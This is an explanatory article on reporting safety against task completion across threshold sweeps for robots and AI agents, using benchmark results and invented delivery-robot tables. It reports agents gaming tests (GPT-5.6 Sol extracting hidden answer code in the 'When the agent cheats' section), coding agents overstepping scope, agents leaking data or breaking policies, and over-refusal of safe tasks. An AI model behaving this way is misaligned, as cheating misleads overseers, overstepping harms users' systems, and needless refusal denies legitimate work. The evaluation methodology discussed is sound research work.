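# Reporting safety against task completion across threshold sweeps

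## Systems with an adjustable safety threshold

Delivery robots, self-driving cars, factory arms and software agents built on language models often have an adjustable safety threshold. This cut-off on estimated risk or confidence determines whether the system continues on its own or hands over to a more cautious fallback, often a person. Moving the threshold changes both how often the system causes harm and how often it completes its task. A result at one setting is therefore a poor guide to performance at another, and whoever chooses the setting can pick one that makes the system look good.

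A meal-delivery robot, for example, might use camera and laser readings to estimate, several times a second, the probability that continuing will lead to a collision or some other harm. The operating company has set the limit at 0.20. For most of the trip the estimate stays near 0.02. When the robot reaches a burst water main with fencing across half the pavement, the estimate rises to 0.35, so the robot brakes and a remote employee receives the camera feed and takes over. With the limit at 0.40, the robot would have tried to get past on its own.

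Similar robots are already on the streets. Nefedov (2026), in *Context is king*, describes the system at Avride, where he heads autonomous delivery. Avride's robots drive themselves and send a camera snapshot to the cloud every few seconds. A vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) checks the snapshots for unusual or sensitive situations, such as an active crime scene. If it tags a situation as critical, a remote assistant joins the live feed. Avride's alert is triggered by tags, whereas the robot above uses a number. Nefedov gives no figures for false alarms or misses. Even mild scenes can stop a robot. Burk Chun, a co-founder of Serve Robotics, told Fortune (2025) that a delivery robot in Los Angeles froze in front of a pet baby goat.

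### Score, threshold and deferral

The number that the software computes is the score, and the threshold is the cut-off on it. Deferral is what happens on the wrong side of the cut-off: the machine stops, asks a person or switches to a fallback (a simpler, more cautious routine) instead of acting. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, write the rule in one line. With u(x) for the uncertainty score of an input x, and τ for the threshold:

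π(x) = 1 (act) if u(x) ≤ τ, and π(x) = 0 (defer) otherwise.

A lower τ is stricter here because fewer inputs pass. The direction reverses when a high score means a good plan. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a supervision layer for simulated self-driving cars, scores each path the car's planner proposes and lets it through only if the score reaches the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. "Strict" and "permissive" are therefore easier terms to use than "low" and "high", since a strict setting defers more readily in both cases.

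The scores that systems compare with a threshold come from many sources. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that when a robot runs on a model that produces its output token by token, the spread of the model's probabilities over the next token can trigger a request for human correction. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that calls a human supervisor when a situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement among several trained versions of the robot's controller, and risk by a learned estimate of the probability that the task will fail. Control returns to the robot once its intended action agrees with the supervisor's and the risk has dropped below a second threshold. The survey warns that the method cannot replace physical safety mechanisms, because it estimates the risk of failing at the task, not the risk of hurting somebody.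 A simple comparison system in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses a cruder trigger, raising an alert when an exploring robot has moved less than four centimetres in more than 12 seconds.

What the machine does after deferring can matter as much as the threshold. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm carrying conductive objects past the two terminals of a charged battery, where coming close to both at once could cause a short circuit. A filter blocked any movement that would bring the object within 20 millimetres of both terminals. With the same arm and threshold, the arm finished 14.6% of its episodes when it held still after a block, with a hazard in 3.6%, and finished 42.7% when it backed away, with a hazard in 1.6%.

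Handing control to a person does not guarantee safety either. In March 2026, a Coco Robotics robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after a remote operator chose to steer it around a post and through the shelter, according to the company's account in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). Stopping can also cause problems. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which first responders had to reach remote assistance for a self-driving vehicle or disable its self-driving system by hand.

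An episode is one attempt at one task, from its start to success, failure, a stop or a time limit. For the delivery robot, an episode is one trip. An unsafe event is an outcome or action that evaluators define in advance as harmful or forbidden, though people disagree about what should count. Running a batch of episodes at one threshold gives an unsafe-event rate and a completion rate, and the threshold together with these two rates is an operating point. A threshold sweep repeats the batch over a range of thresholds and keeps everything else the same, including the tasks, the model and the fallback.

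### Why a stricter setting usually lowers both rates

When a system makes each decision separately, every input that passes at a limit of 0.10 also passes at 0.20. Tightening the limit can therefore only remove actions, so neither the number of harmful actions nor the number of useful ones can rise. With a good score, harmful actions make up a larger share of the removed actions than of all the actions allowed before the limit was tightened.

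One of Gaus and colleagues' classifiers labels human activities in first-person video with 63.5% accuracy. A robot that acted on every label would take 63.5 correct actions and 36.5 wrong ones per hundred inputs. If it acted only on the most confident tenth of the labels, 19.9% of its actions would be wrong, or about eight correct actions and two wrong ones per hundred inputs. This would prevent most of the errors but also most of the correct actions. The team then connected the labels to a simple simulated robot that had to choose a way through a narrow passage. Its collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 as the thresholds let it act alone more often.

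An episode, however, is usually a chain of decisions, and deferring at one step changes the robot's state at the next. The subset argument then no longer holds, and safety and completion can change unevenly as the threshold rises. *AutoAgent0* includes a sweep of six thresholds over 34 simulated driving routes. At the default setting of 0.43, 88.2% of routes succeeded, with two collisions. At 0.60, success fell to 76.5%, with one collision. The strictest setting, 0.84, had no collisions, but only 64.7% of routes succeeded and 12 hit the time limit, compared with two at the default. These three settings show the usual tradeoff between safety and completion. But the most permissive setting was worse than the default on both, with six collisions and 70.6% success. A setting of 0.45, barely stricter than the default, gave five collisions instead of two. Counts this small could easily vary by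 chance.

Sometimes caution barely reduces task completion. In the battery simulation, the arm without a filter finished 44.8% of its episodes and met the hazard in 26.9% of them. The filter with the retreat reduced the hazard rate to 1.6% and lowered completion by about two percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

Intervention can also make an agent less successful. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a language-model agent on a question-answering benchmark, with a monitor that rolled the agent back when the predicted chance of failure passed a threshold. Without intervention, the agent succeeded on 57% of the questions. With it, success ranged from 43% to 54% at six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9, with no steady trend. Rollbacks disrupted more runs than they repaired, and adjusting the threshold within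 that range did not overcome this.

Caution can slow a system down without leaving tasks unfinished. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a safety monitor that slowed a factory robot near workers added an estimated 9% to production time, based on replayed sensor data from the production of only ten motors. Such delays lower the completion rate only if the evaluation sets a time limit. The paper's separate task trials do set one, giving the robot 20 seconds.

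### Four ways an episode can end

An episode can complete its task or fail, and either way it can be safe or unsafe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls the four possible outcomes safe success, unsafe success, unsafe failure and safe failure. The letters below stand for the number of episodes in each cell.

| | No unsafe event | At least one unsafe event |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | *a*: completed safely | *b*: completed unsafely |
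| Task not finished | *d*: unfinished and safe | *c*: unfinished and unsafe |

A trip counts in *a* when the robot delivers the meal without incident, and in *b* when it delivers the meal but knocks over a pedestrian on the way. It counts in *c* when the robot drives through the glass of a bus shelter and stays there. It counts in *d* when the robot stops at the water main and hands over control, at least if a handover ends the episode. Cell *d* mixes sensible caution with needless stops, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends splitting it.

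Every episode falls into exactly one cell, so the four counts add up to the number of episodes, *N*. The rates follow:

- completion rate = (*a* + *b*) / *N*
- unsafe-event rate = (*b* + *c*) / *N*
- safe-completion rate = *a* / *N*

A trip with three collisions counts once in the unsafe-event rate. The completion rate and the unsafe-event rate alone do not determine the safe-completion rate, because both include cell *b*, the completed episodes with an unsafe event. Suppose a system finishes 88% of its episodes and has unsafe events in 8%. Its safe-completion rate is 80% if all the unsafe events occurred in finished episodes, and 88% if they all occurred in unfinished ones. Readers need the four counts to distinguish these cases.

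The difference matters in practice because the proportions in each cell vary widely between evaluations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. On simulated tabletop tasks, fifteen of the models finished more than 90% of their episodes, but each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. Because these models failed so rarely, most of those violations must fall in *b*. One weaker model, OpenVLA-7B, had the lowest rate of unsafe successes, at 10.8% of all episodes, but its full unsafe-event rate was 22.6% because it also broke rules in many episodes where it failed the task.

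Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *AeroCopilotBench*, when they put 12 language models through aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. Of 2,628 episodes, the models completed 1,024 safely and 20 unsafely. Of the episodes they did not complete, 276 were unsafe and 1,308 were safe. The completion rate was 39.7%, the unsafe-event rate 11.3% and the safe-completion rate 39.0%. Checking only the completed episodes for violations would have missed 93% of the unsafe episodes.

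Some evaluations merge cells from the start. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents notice that an ordinary request has a dangerous consequence, sorts attempts into safe completion, deferral and unsafe. An attempt with a harmful action counts as unsafe whether or not the agent finished the task. That suits a benchmark meant mainly to measure harm, but readers can't recover the completion rate from these categories.

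### Two invented delivery robots

The following figures are invented. Two delivery robots, system A and system B, each make 1,000 trips at each of three threshold settings. The routes and the definition of an unsafe event are the same for both. A trip that ends in a handover counts as unfinished.

| System and setting | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Unfinished, unsafe | Unfinished, safe | Completion rate | Unsafe-event rate | Safe-completion rate |
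|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, permissive | 820 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 88.0% | 8.0% | 82.0% |
| A, middle | 740 | 22 | 8 | 230 | 76.2% | 3.0% | 74.0% |
| A, strict | 480 | 4 | 6 | 510 | 48.4% | 1.0% | 48.0% |
| B, permissive | 860 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 94.0% | 10.0% | 86.0% |
| B, middle | 700 | 32 | 8 | 260 | 73.2% | 4.0% | 70.0% |
| B, strict | 560 | 6 | 4 | 430 | 56.6% | 1.0% | 56.0% |

At system A's permissive setting, the completion rate is (820 + 60) / 1,000, the unsafe event rate is (60 + 20) / 1,000 and the safe completion rate is 820 / 1,000. Each row is one operating point, and each system's three rows form a very short sweep.

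As the threshold gets stricter, both systems have fewer unsafe trips and complete fewer deliveries, and they lose more deliveries for each unsafe trip avoided. Moving A from the permissive to the middle setting reduces trips with an unsafe event by 50 and completed deliveries by 118, a little over two lost deliveries for each unsafe trip avoided. Moving it from middle to strict avoids another 20 unsafe trips but loses another 278 deliveries, or about 14 for each.

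The labels permissive, middle and strict are specific to each system. A score of 0.20 from A's software need not mean the same as 0.20 from B's, so matching rows by label would be arbitrary. Gaus and colleagues faced this problem with their own scores and matched thresholds by the share of decisions that the robot carried out itself.

Suppose a city will license only one of the two robots, and its officials are using this table to decide which is better.

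## What counts as an unsafe event and as a completed task

Before the officials compare the two robots, they need to know what counted as an unsafe event and as a completed delivery. At the middle settings, system A had an unsafe event on 30 trips and system B on 40. Suppose that A injured somebody on six of those trips and only scraped fences or parked cars on the other 24, while B injured somebody on two trips and only scraped things on the other 38. A would then have the lower unsafe-event rate but three times as many trips with an injury. Completion rates also depend on the definition. If a meal left at the wrong door counts as delivered, both rates rise, probably by different amounts.

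### Which events count

Separate rates for minor and serious events would show the officials the difference in injuries, if the evaluators set the severity levels in advance. But serious events are rare, and two or six in 1,000 trips are weak evidence about the next 1,000, so evaluators often count near misses too, as aviation does with its near mid-air collision measure. A near miss needs a numerical definition, such as passing within 30 centimetres of a pedestrian, and the count is useful only to the extent that it tracks actual harm. A robot that steers precisely through crowds could have many near misses and few collisions. If an evaluator adds near misses to collisions, the near misses will usually make up most of the total.

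Benchmarks for software agents mostly count broken rules, whether or not any harm follows. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the violations by what went wrong. They gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine work on software infrastructure (DevOps), such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. They phrased each request in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague about the action or its target, and with or without cues that a mistake could spread to shared systems. A script compared the system's state before and after each run.

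A run was a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing else. It had a wrong target if the agent changed another object, such as a colleague's branch. It had excess scope if the agent did something broader or more destructive than the task required, even to the right object. A run could have both faults, and Ji and colleagues call a run with either one an overstep. If the agent neither performed the intended action nor overstepped, the run was an under-completion. Deleting the wrong test file and deleting a production database would each add one to the wrong-target count, so the categories show the type of mistake but not how much harm it did.

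The unsafe-event rate counts an episode only once, even if it contains several unsafe events. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2025) also reports a Risk Ratio, which counts every violation. The benchmark gives web-browsing agents 222 office tasks, along with policies such as asking the user before deleting a record. For each type of policy, the Risk Ratio is the number of violations divided by the number of policies of that type. The agent AgentWorkflowMemory broke the consent policies 37 times, and WorkArena-Legacy broke them four times. The ratio measures how often agents break policies, although Levy and colleagues present it as a sign of severity. Skipping the confirmation before saving a form counts as much as skipping it before deleting a customer record.

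Some unsafe attempts fail, for instance when an agent tries to delete a protected file but lacks permission to delete it. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) scored seven language models on 356 tasks in two ways. A script for each task checked the final state for damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. A language model acting as judge read the whole run and also marked failed unsafe attempts. The judge found unsafe behaviour in 72.7% of o3-mini's runs, the highest rate of the seven, while the scripts found damage in 32.3%, the lowest. Both methods gave Claude Sonnet 4 a rate of 49.1%, which was the lowest of the judge's rates and the second highest of the scripts'.

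Failed attempts explain only part of o3-mini's gap. The judge could also flag harmful messages, which the scripts could not detect. In the other direction, the judge mistakenly rated between 6% and 15% of tasks as safe, depending on the model, when the script had found damage. Both the scripts' and the judge's rates are worth publishing, because the scripts' rate is closer to the damage done under the test's permissions, and the judge's rate gives some idea of what the same agent might do with wider permissions.

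### What the rate is divided by

Both rates exclude runs in which the agent got stuck before it encountered anything dangerous, often because it could not log in or navigate a website. These runs made up 35% to 49% of the tasks, depending on the model. o3-mini got stuck in 43.3% of tasks and behaved unsafely in 72.7% of the rest, which is about 41% of all tasks. The 72.7% figure estimates how often the model behaves unsafely once it faces a risk, while the 41% figure estimates how often a user who gives it these tasks will get unsafe behaviour. The 41% figure will rise if a later version gets better at logging in.

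The rates for the delivery robots use all trips as the denominator, and at their strict settings the two robots tie, with 10 unsafe trips in 1,000. But A completed only 484 deliveries at that setting. Its row, recomputed per completed task, is:

10 unsafe trips / 484 completed deliveries = 2.1 per 100 deliveries.

B completed 566 deliveries, so it had 1.8 unsafe trips per 100 completed deliveries. A city that wants a fixed number of meals delivered, and sends another robot whenever one abandons a delivery, would see more unsafe trips with A. The share of completed deliveries that were unsafe sounds similar, but for A it is only 4 / 484, or 0.8%. It leaves out the six unsafe trips that never reached the customer, which gives a company that wants to look safe a reason to prefer it.

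The improvement also looks different when measured by distance instead of by trip. Suppose that A's 1,000 trips add up to 1,600 kilometres at the permissive setting and 1,000 kilometres at the strict one, where the robot often stops on the way. Unsafe trips fall from 80 to 10, which is an eightfold improvement per trip. Per 100 kilometres they fall from five to one, a fivefold improvement. The rest of the improvement per trip came from driving less. Rates per hour fall when a robot waits at the kerb for a remote employee, because waiting adds safe hours without any work being done. Rates per action depend on how the software divides up its work, so an agent that reads a file in twenty small steps instead of one has a lower rate of unsafe actions for the same damage.

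In the DevOps study, the difference between two systems depends on which runs are counted. The coding tool Claude Code with the model Haiku 4.5 overstepped in 27.0% of all its runs, the lowest rate of the five combinations tested. The tool OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate, at 46.3%. But Claude Code with Haiku acted in only about 48% of its runs, compared with 83% for OpenCode with DeepSeek. Both overstepped in about 56% of the runs in which they acted, so Haiku's lower overall rate came entirely from acting less often. The abstract gives the overstep range as 55.8% to 67.8% of "runs", and only the body of the paper makes clear that these are runs in which the agent acted.

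### Restraint and inability

Acting less often is good if the system holds back when it should. An unfinished episode with no unsafe event may mean that the system recognised a danger and stopped, or that it never got far enough to cause one. Ji and colleagues had a language model sort the final messages of agents that had not acted into questions to the user, refusals and deferrals. They use "deferral" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean dry runs, plans and other stops without a question. A human annotator checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 85.

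Claude Code with Haiku asked a question in 44.5% of all runs and OpenCode with DeepSeek in 1.7%. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5%. The surrounding software also affected how often a model asked. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex tool but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking.

The under-completion rates are hard to use. By the study's definitions, every run is a safe success, an overstep or an under-completion, so the three rates should add up to 100%, but the published rates add up to between 115% and 121%. The error is probably in the under-completion column, because the safe-success and overstep rates agree with the shares of runs in which the agents acted. That column may include every run without the intended action, even those with an overstep.

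An agent can ask a question or refuse a task when caution isn't warranted, so *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each unsafe task with a safe twin. In one pair, a user asks an agent to pay a registered request for $42,800. The employee who approved the payment has a limit of $30,000 in the unsafe version, where the agent should hold back, and $50,000 in the safe version, where it should pay. The request and the tools are identical, and the agent can tell the versions apart only by checking the facts. An agent that always refuses would score perfectly on the unsafe half and zero on the safe half.

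The benchmark has 300 such pairs. With all the facts available, Qwen3-14B completed 92.0% of the safe tasks but also carried out the prohibited action in 77.3% of the unsafe ones. GPT-6-Luna carried out only 3.0% of the prohibited actions but completed just 51.0% of the safe tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash carried out 4.0% and completed 66.3%. If only the unsafe tasks were reported, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would look almost equally good, and readers would have little reason to question how much of GPT-6-Luna's low unsafe rate reflects restraint.

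Zhang and colleagues then removed facts that the agent needed, such as the approver's limit, from the output of its ordinary tools. GPT-6-Luna carried out a prohibited action at least once on 21.0% of the tasks, and its failure rate averaged over the omissions tested for each task was 7.9%. The larger figure counts a task as failed after one bad run, so testing more omissions can only raise it. The number of omissions tested differed between models.

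In a further test, the agents could recover the missing facts by querying an audit tool. Each pair had a safe and an unsafe version of a task, and to pass it an agent had to make the query, complete the safe version and hold back in the unsafe one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 58.4% of pairs on average and GPT-6-Luna 30.5%. Qwen3-14B completed 94.7% of the safe tasks, but it recovered the facts before completing the task in only 15.4%. Most of its completions were safe only because the payment, shipment or deletion happened to be allowed, and a plain completion rate counts these as full successes.

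Half of the twin tasks are prohibited, a far higher share than most office workers would give an agent, so the results on either half don't predict how often the agent would cause trouble in ordinary use. The unsafe half also counts releasing a cancelled order the same as deleting a production database whose last backup failed.

### Scores that combine safety and completion

Several benchmarks combine safety and task completion into one score. Levy and colleagues' score, Completion under Policy, is the safe-completion rate, with any broken policy counted as an unsafe event. The three agents they tested completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy.

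AgentWorkflowMemory completed 34% of the tasks, and completed 20% without violating any policy. WebVoyager completed 12.8%, and 10.3% without a violation. About four-fifths of WebVoyager's completions were therefore free of violations, compared with about three-fifths of AgentWorkflowMemory's. A buyer who compared only these proportions would choose the least capable of the three agents. Levy and colleagues attribute the small gap between WebVoyager's two completion rates to lack of ability, because the agent seldom reached the pages where the policies applied.

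Completion under Policy gives the same score of zero to a harmless failure, a destructive failure and a completed task with one missing confirmation. The score also depends on how many rules the evaluators write. It was 18.2% on tasks with a single policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although plain completion hardly changed. Adding minor rules to a benchmark will therefore lower agents' scores even if their behavior doesn't change. Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't interchangeable either. These results come from the 222-task version, while the preprint *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) lists 375 tasks.

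The main score in the cockpit benchmark by Yuan and colleagues follows the same principle. An episode succeeds only if the model reaches every goal of the emergency procedure without breaking a safety constraint, and a violation still counts if the model later puts the switch back. The constraints come from the handbooks of two light aircraft. Each model attempted each of the 73 tasks three times, without access to the text of the emergency procedures.

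Yuan and colleagues also publish the share of episodes that were safe but incomplete and the share with a violation. Gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max succeeded almost equally often, in 59.4% and 58.9% of episodes, but failed differently. Gemini was safe but incomplete in 40.2% of episodes and broke a constraint in 0.5%, or about one episode out of 219. Qwen was safe but incomplete in 31.5% and broke a constraint in 9.6%, or about 21 episodes.

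The label "safe but incomplete" can overstate safety in an aircraft emergency, where leaving a step undone can be fatal. In 1,068 of the incomplete episodes across all 12 models, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restoring engine power, but missed some of the others. In the other 516, it missed a critical goal. Only 276 incomplete episodes involved a violation, so at least 240 of those 516 counted as safe. The classification also doesn't distinguish a model that held back on purpose from one that did not know the next step.

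The score also doesn't measure consistency across attempts. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest success rate, at 72.6% of episodes, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks.

### The same scenarios in two laboratories

Even when testers share the same scenarios, the rates depend on who builds the rest of the test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint experiment by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. They tested whether three unnamed language models leaked data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. Each institute contributed six scenarios and ran all 12 in its own software, ten times per model. A fourth model played the user and judged the runs against yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety.

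The models met every criterion in 16.7% to 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 15.0% to 35.0% of Korea's, depending on the model and on which institute had written the scenarios. Model B had the highest rate in both sets of runs, on the same six scenarios from Singapore. It was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, so nearly all of the difference between its two highest rates was in correctness. Singapore's agents talked to the simulated user directly, while Korea's had to call a tool to ask a question. The institutes also used different limits on run length and different versions of some office tools. They left these differences in on purpose, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

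Part of another gap, between Singapore's and Korea's results for Model B, comes from which runs each counted. On the Korean scenarios, Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs for reaching the length limit, while Korea excluded none. Model B met every criterion in 20 of the 55 runs that Singapore kept, or 36.4%, compared with 31.7% in Korea. If Model B's five excluded runs count as failures, Singapore's figure drops to 33.3% and the gap shrinks from 4.7 percentage points to 1.6.

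Scoring whole runs instead of individual criteria has a larger effect. On its own scenarios, Singapore found that Model C met 80.0% of the correctness criteria and 86.9% of the safety criteria that applied, but met all of them in only 23.3% of runs. A run that misses one criterion out of ten can still be unsafe, for example if the model emails the customer's private access token to a colleague.

To account for inability, Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent never took the step it concerned. For example, an agent that sends no email gets no credit for leaving passwords out of it. In Korea's runs of its own scenarios, 19.1% of the safety criteria were not applicable for Model C, which met 80.2% of the rest. If the institutes had counted the inapplicable criteria as met, its score would have been 84.0%.

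Human reviewers checked about a tenth of the runs. They agreed with the model judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and on 390 of 408 in Korea's. Most disagreements were about how to interpret the rules, not what the agent had done. In one case, an agent was told to summarise a list of software issues and remove the sensitive details, but it read only the titles. The judge credited it with protecting the sensitive data because none appeared in the summary. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never opened the issues and so had not shown whether it would remove the details.

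### When the agent cheats

Disagreement over what counts as a completed task can change a headline figure more than tenfold. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. There were more than 100 tasks, ranging from a few minutes to a day of human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR summarises such results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

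GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model that it had tested in the same setup. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
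|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting detected cheating attempts as failures resembles Completion under Policy, since the model gets credit only for work within the rules. Counting them as successes gives plain completion. Leaving them out changes the denominator, and it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. All three figures depend on how much of the cheating METR caught, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

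## How a threshold sweep is run and plotted

City officials can learn little from three settings per robot about what happens between or beyond those settings. Before running a fuller sweep, evaluators freeze everything except the threshold, including the software version and the time limit. If the company fixes a steering bug halfway through, the later settings will look better for a reason unrelated to caution.

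### Choosing the settings

The grid of thresholds should include one so permissive that the system always acts, which shows what the system does without its safety mechanism. It should also include one so strict that the system always defers, because stopping is not always safe and this run shows what the fallback does alone.

Between the extremes, evenly spaced thresholds can be a poor choice because scores often bunch together. In the study by Gaus and colleagues, a threshold of 0.476 let the robot act on 80% of the inputs in one dataset, but in another dataset 0.014 was enough. With thresholds of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, only the zero setting would have let the robot act on less than 80% of the second dataset. Evaluators can avoid this by spacing thresholds according to the share of decisions each one lets through. They should calculate those shares on calibration data that they don't use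 to report results.

### Same tasks, same chances

Every setting then gets the same tasks, the same starting positions and, in a simulation, the same random seeds, which fix the sequence of random numbers a program draws. Otherwise the strict setting might look safer only because it was tested on quieter streets. Shared tasks also let evaluators compare settings run by run. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* includes such a comparison for language-model agents. In one condition, intervening rescued seven runs that had failed without it and spoiled 11 that had succeeded, but the success rates alone would show only a net loss of four.

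Using the same seed is not always enough when a simulation takes all its random numbers from one stream, as *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains. Suppose a simulated delivery robot stops, and the program draws an extra number to decide how long the remote employee takes to respond. Every later draw shifts by one place, so a pedestrian who would have stepped off the kerb six minutes later now stays put, even though the stop should not affect them. Tying each random number to a particular event prevents this. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) does this for disease models, giving each decision by each simulated person at each time step its own numbers.

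After each run, the evaluators record which of the four cells it falls into, the number of deferrals and the time taken. They then plot one point per setting, with the unsafe-event rate on the horizontal axis and the completion rate on the vertical axis, so better results lie towards the top left. Each point needs a label giving its threshold, or readers can't tell which one is the default. The counts for the four cells belong in a table next to the plot.

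### Why old logs can mislead

A sweep needs fewer runs if testers record one batch without any deferrals and then calculate which runs each threshold would have stopped. But the log records only what happened when the system carried on, so it can't show whether the remote employee would have got the robot past the burst water main, or whether backing away would have caused a different accident. Logs from a strict setting end where the robot stopped, so they can't show what would have happened if it had continued.

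In a simulation, evaluators can go back and try the alternative. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm and its control software every eight or ten steps, then restarted the arm from those states. It used two robot models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on tabletop tasks. Of the 1,562 original episodes, 262 failed, all by reaching the limit of 220 steps. In some of the 128,340 restarts, the arm carried on. In others, it first followed a recovery script: it froze, put down anything it seemed to be holding and pulled back before the model resumed control.

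The team called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 episodes on the harder set of tasks. Of these, 14 contained a recoverable state when the arm could only carry on, and 34 did when it could also use the script. But when the team added heavy noise to the model's movements, the script lowered the count. Of 87 failed episodes, 51 had a recoverable state if the arm carried on, and 41 did if it used the script. The team could not have found either effect in the original logs.

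Restarting is informative only if the restored state behaves like the original. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states, and the arm's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time. A stricter test with the random disturbances switched off still showed a mismatch in the simulated sensor noise, so they had to redo the affected restarts.

The team also calculated whether stopping the arm after an alarm and restarting the task is worthwhile. One monitor raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for too long. With OpenVLA-OFT on the harder tasks, it caught 87.9% of the failures and raised false alarms in 7.25% of the successful episodes. In 100 episodes, about 14 fail and the monitor catches 12 of them. Each catch saves 87 steps on average, and together they save time equivalent to about 1.1 resets, under the team's assumed weighting of steps against resets. A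 false alarm loses the equivalent of about 1.2 resets, including the repeated attempt. The savings therefore offset slightly less than one false alarm per 100 episodes, but the monitor raised about six.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could stop only about 3% of the successful episodes before its false alarms outweighed the benefit of its correct ones. This limit depends on how much harm a failure does. All the failures in these simulations were timeouts, so an alarm could save only time. Preventing an injury would justify many more false alarms.

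### A protective stop at three settings

Old logs are enough when the intervention ends the episode and the stop itself is harmless, because nothing afterwards affects the result. The calculation for stopping and resetting used ordinary logs in this way, assuming the new attempt would be a fresh draw from the same tasks. A protective stop that locks a robot arm in place is a similar case. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the battery-recycling study's, tested such a stop by running it.

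Their system learns a barrier function *B*, which assigns a number to each state of the robot. The number is never negative and is at least 1 outside the permitted workspace. If the function is valid, *B* does not rise on average as the robot moves, and the chance of ever leaving the workspace is at most the value of *B* at the start. The monitor checks whether *B* is in fact tending to rise. It keeps a running product that starts at 1, and after each step it multiplies the product by:

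1 + λ × (change in *B*)

The weight λ depends only on the monitor's past observations. A sustained rise in *B* makes the product grow, and the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches a boundary. If the barrier function is valid, a monitor with a constant boundary of 10 would raise false alarms in at most 10% of episodes.

The team tested three boundaries over 300 steps. The impatient one starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10, the standard one stays at 10, and the patient one starts at about 546 and falls to 10. The impatient boundary reacts sooner but has a weaker guarantee, with false alarms in up to 27% of episodes.

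In simulation, the model π0.5 opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The team injected six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. Each setting had the same 180 faulty runs, with the same starting states and seeds:

| Setting | Left the workspace | Completed the task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 | 12 | 85 |
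| Patient | 65 | 12 | 103 |
| Standard | 40 | 10 | 130 |
| Impatient | 19 | 10 | 151 |

No run falls into both of the first two columns, because every completed run used the weaker of the two pushes, 10 newtons, which never moved the arm out of the workspace. The impatient stop cut the unsafe-event rate from 46.1% to 10.6% and the completion rate from 6.7% to 5.6%. Completion could have fallen by at most 6.7 percentage points, because the faults had already prevented most runs from finishing. Without faults, the robot completed 26 of 30 runs and the monitor raised no alarms.

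The 10-newton push is the most useful case for judging how much caution reduces task completion. The robot completed 12 of those 30 runs without the stop. The impatient monitor raised an alarm in 15, and stopping the robot in those runs lost two completions and prevented no exits from the workspace. The alarms may still have been correct, because the monitor tests whether the barrier function still fits the robot's behaviour and does not predict exits directly. In some runs with stronger faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence to trigger an alarm.

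### ROC and risk–coverage curves

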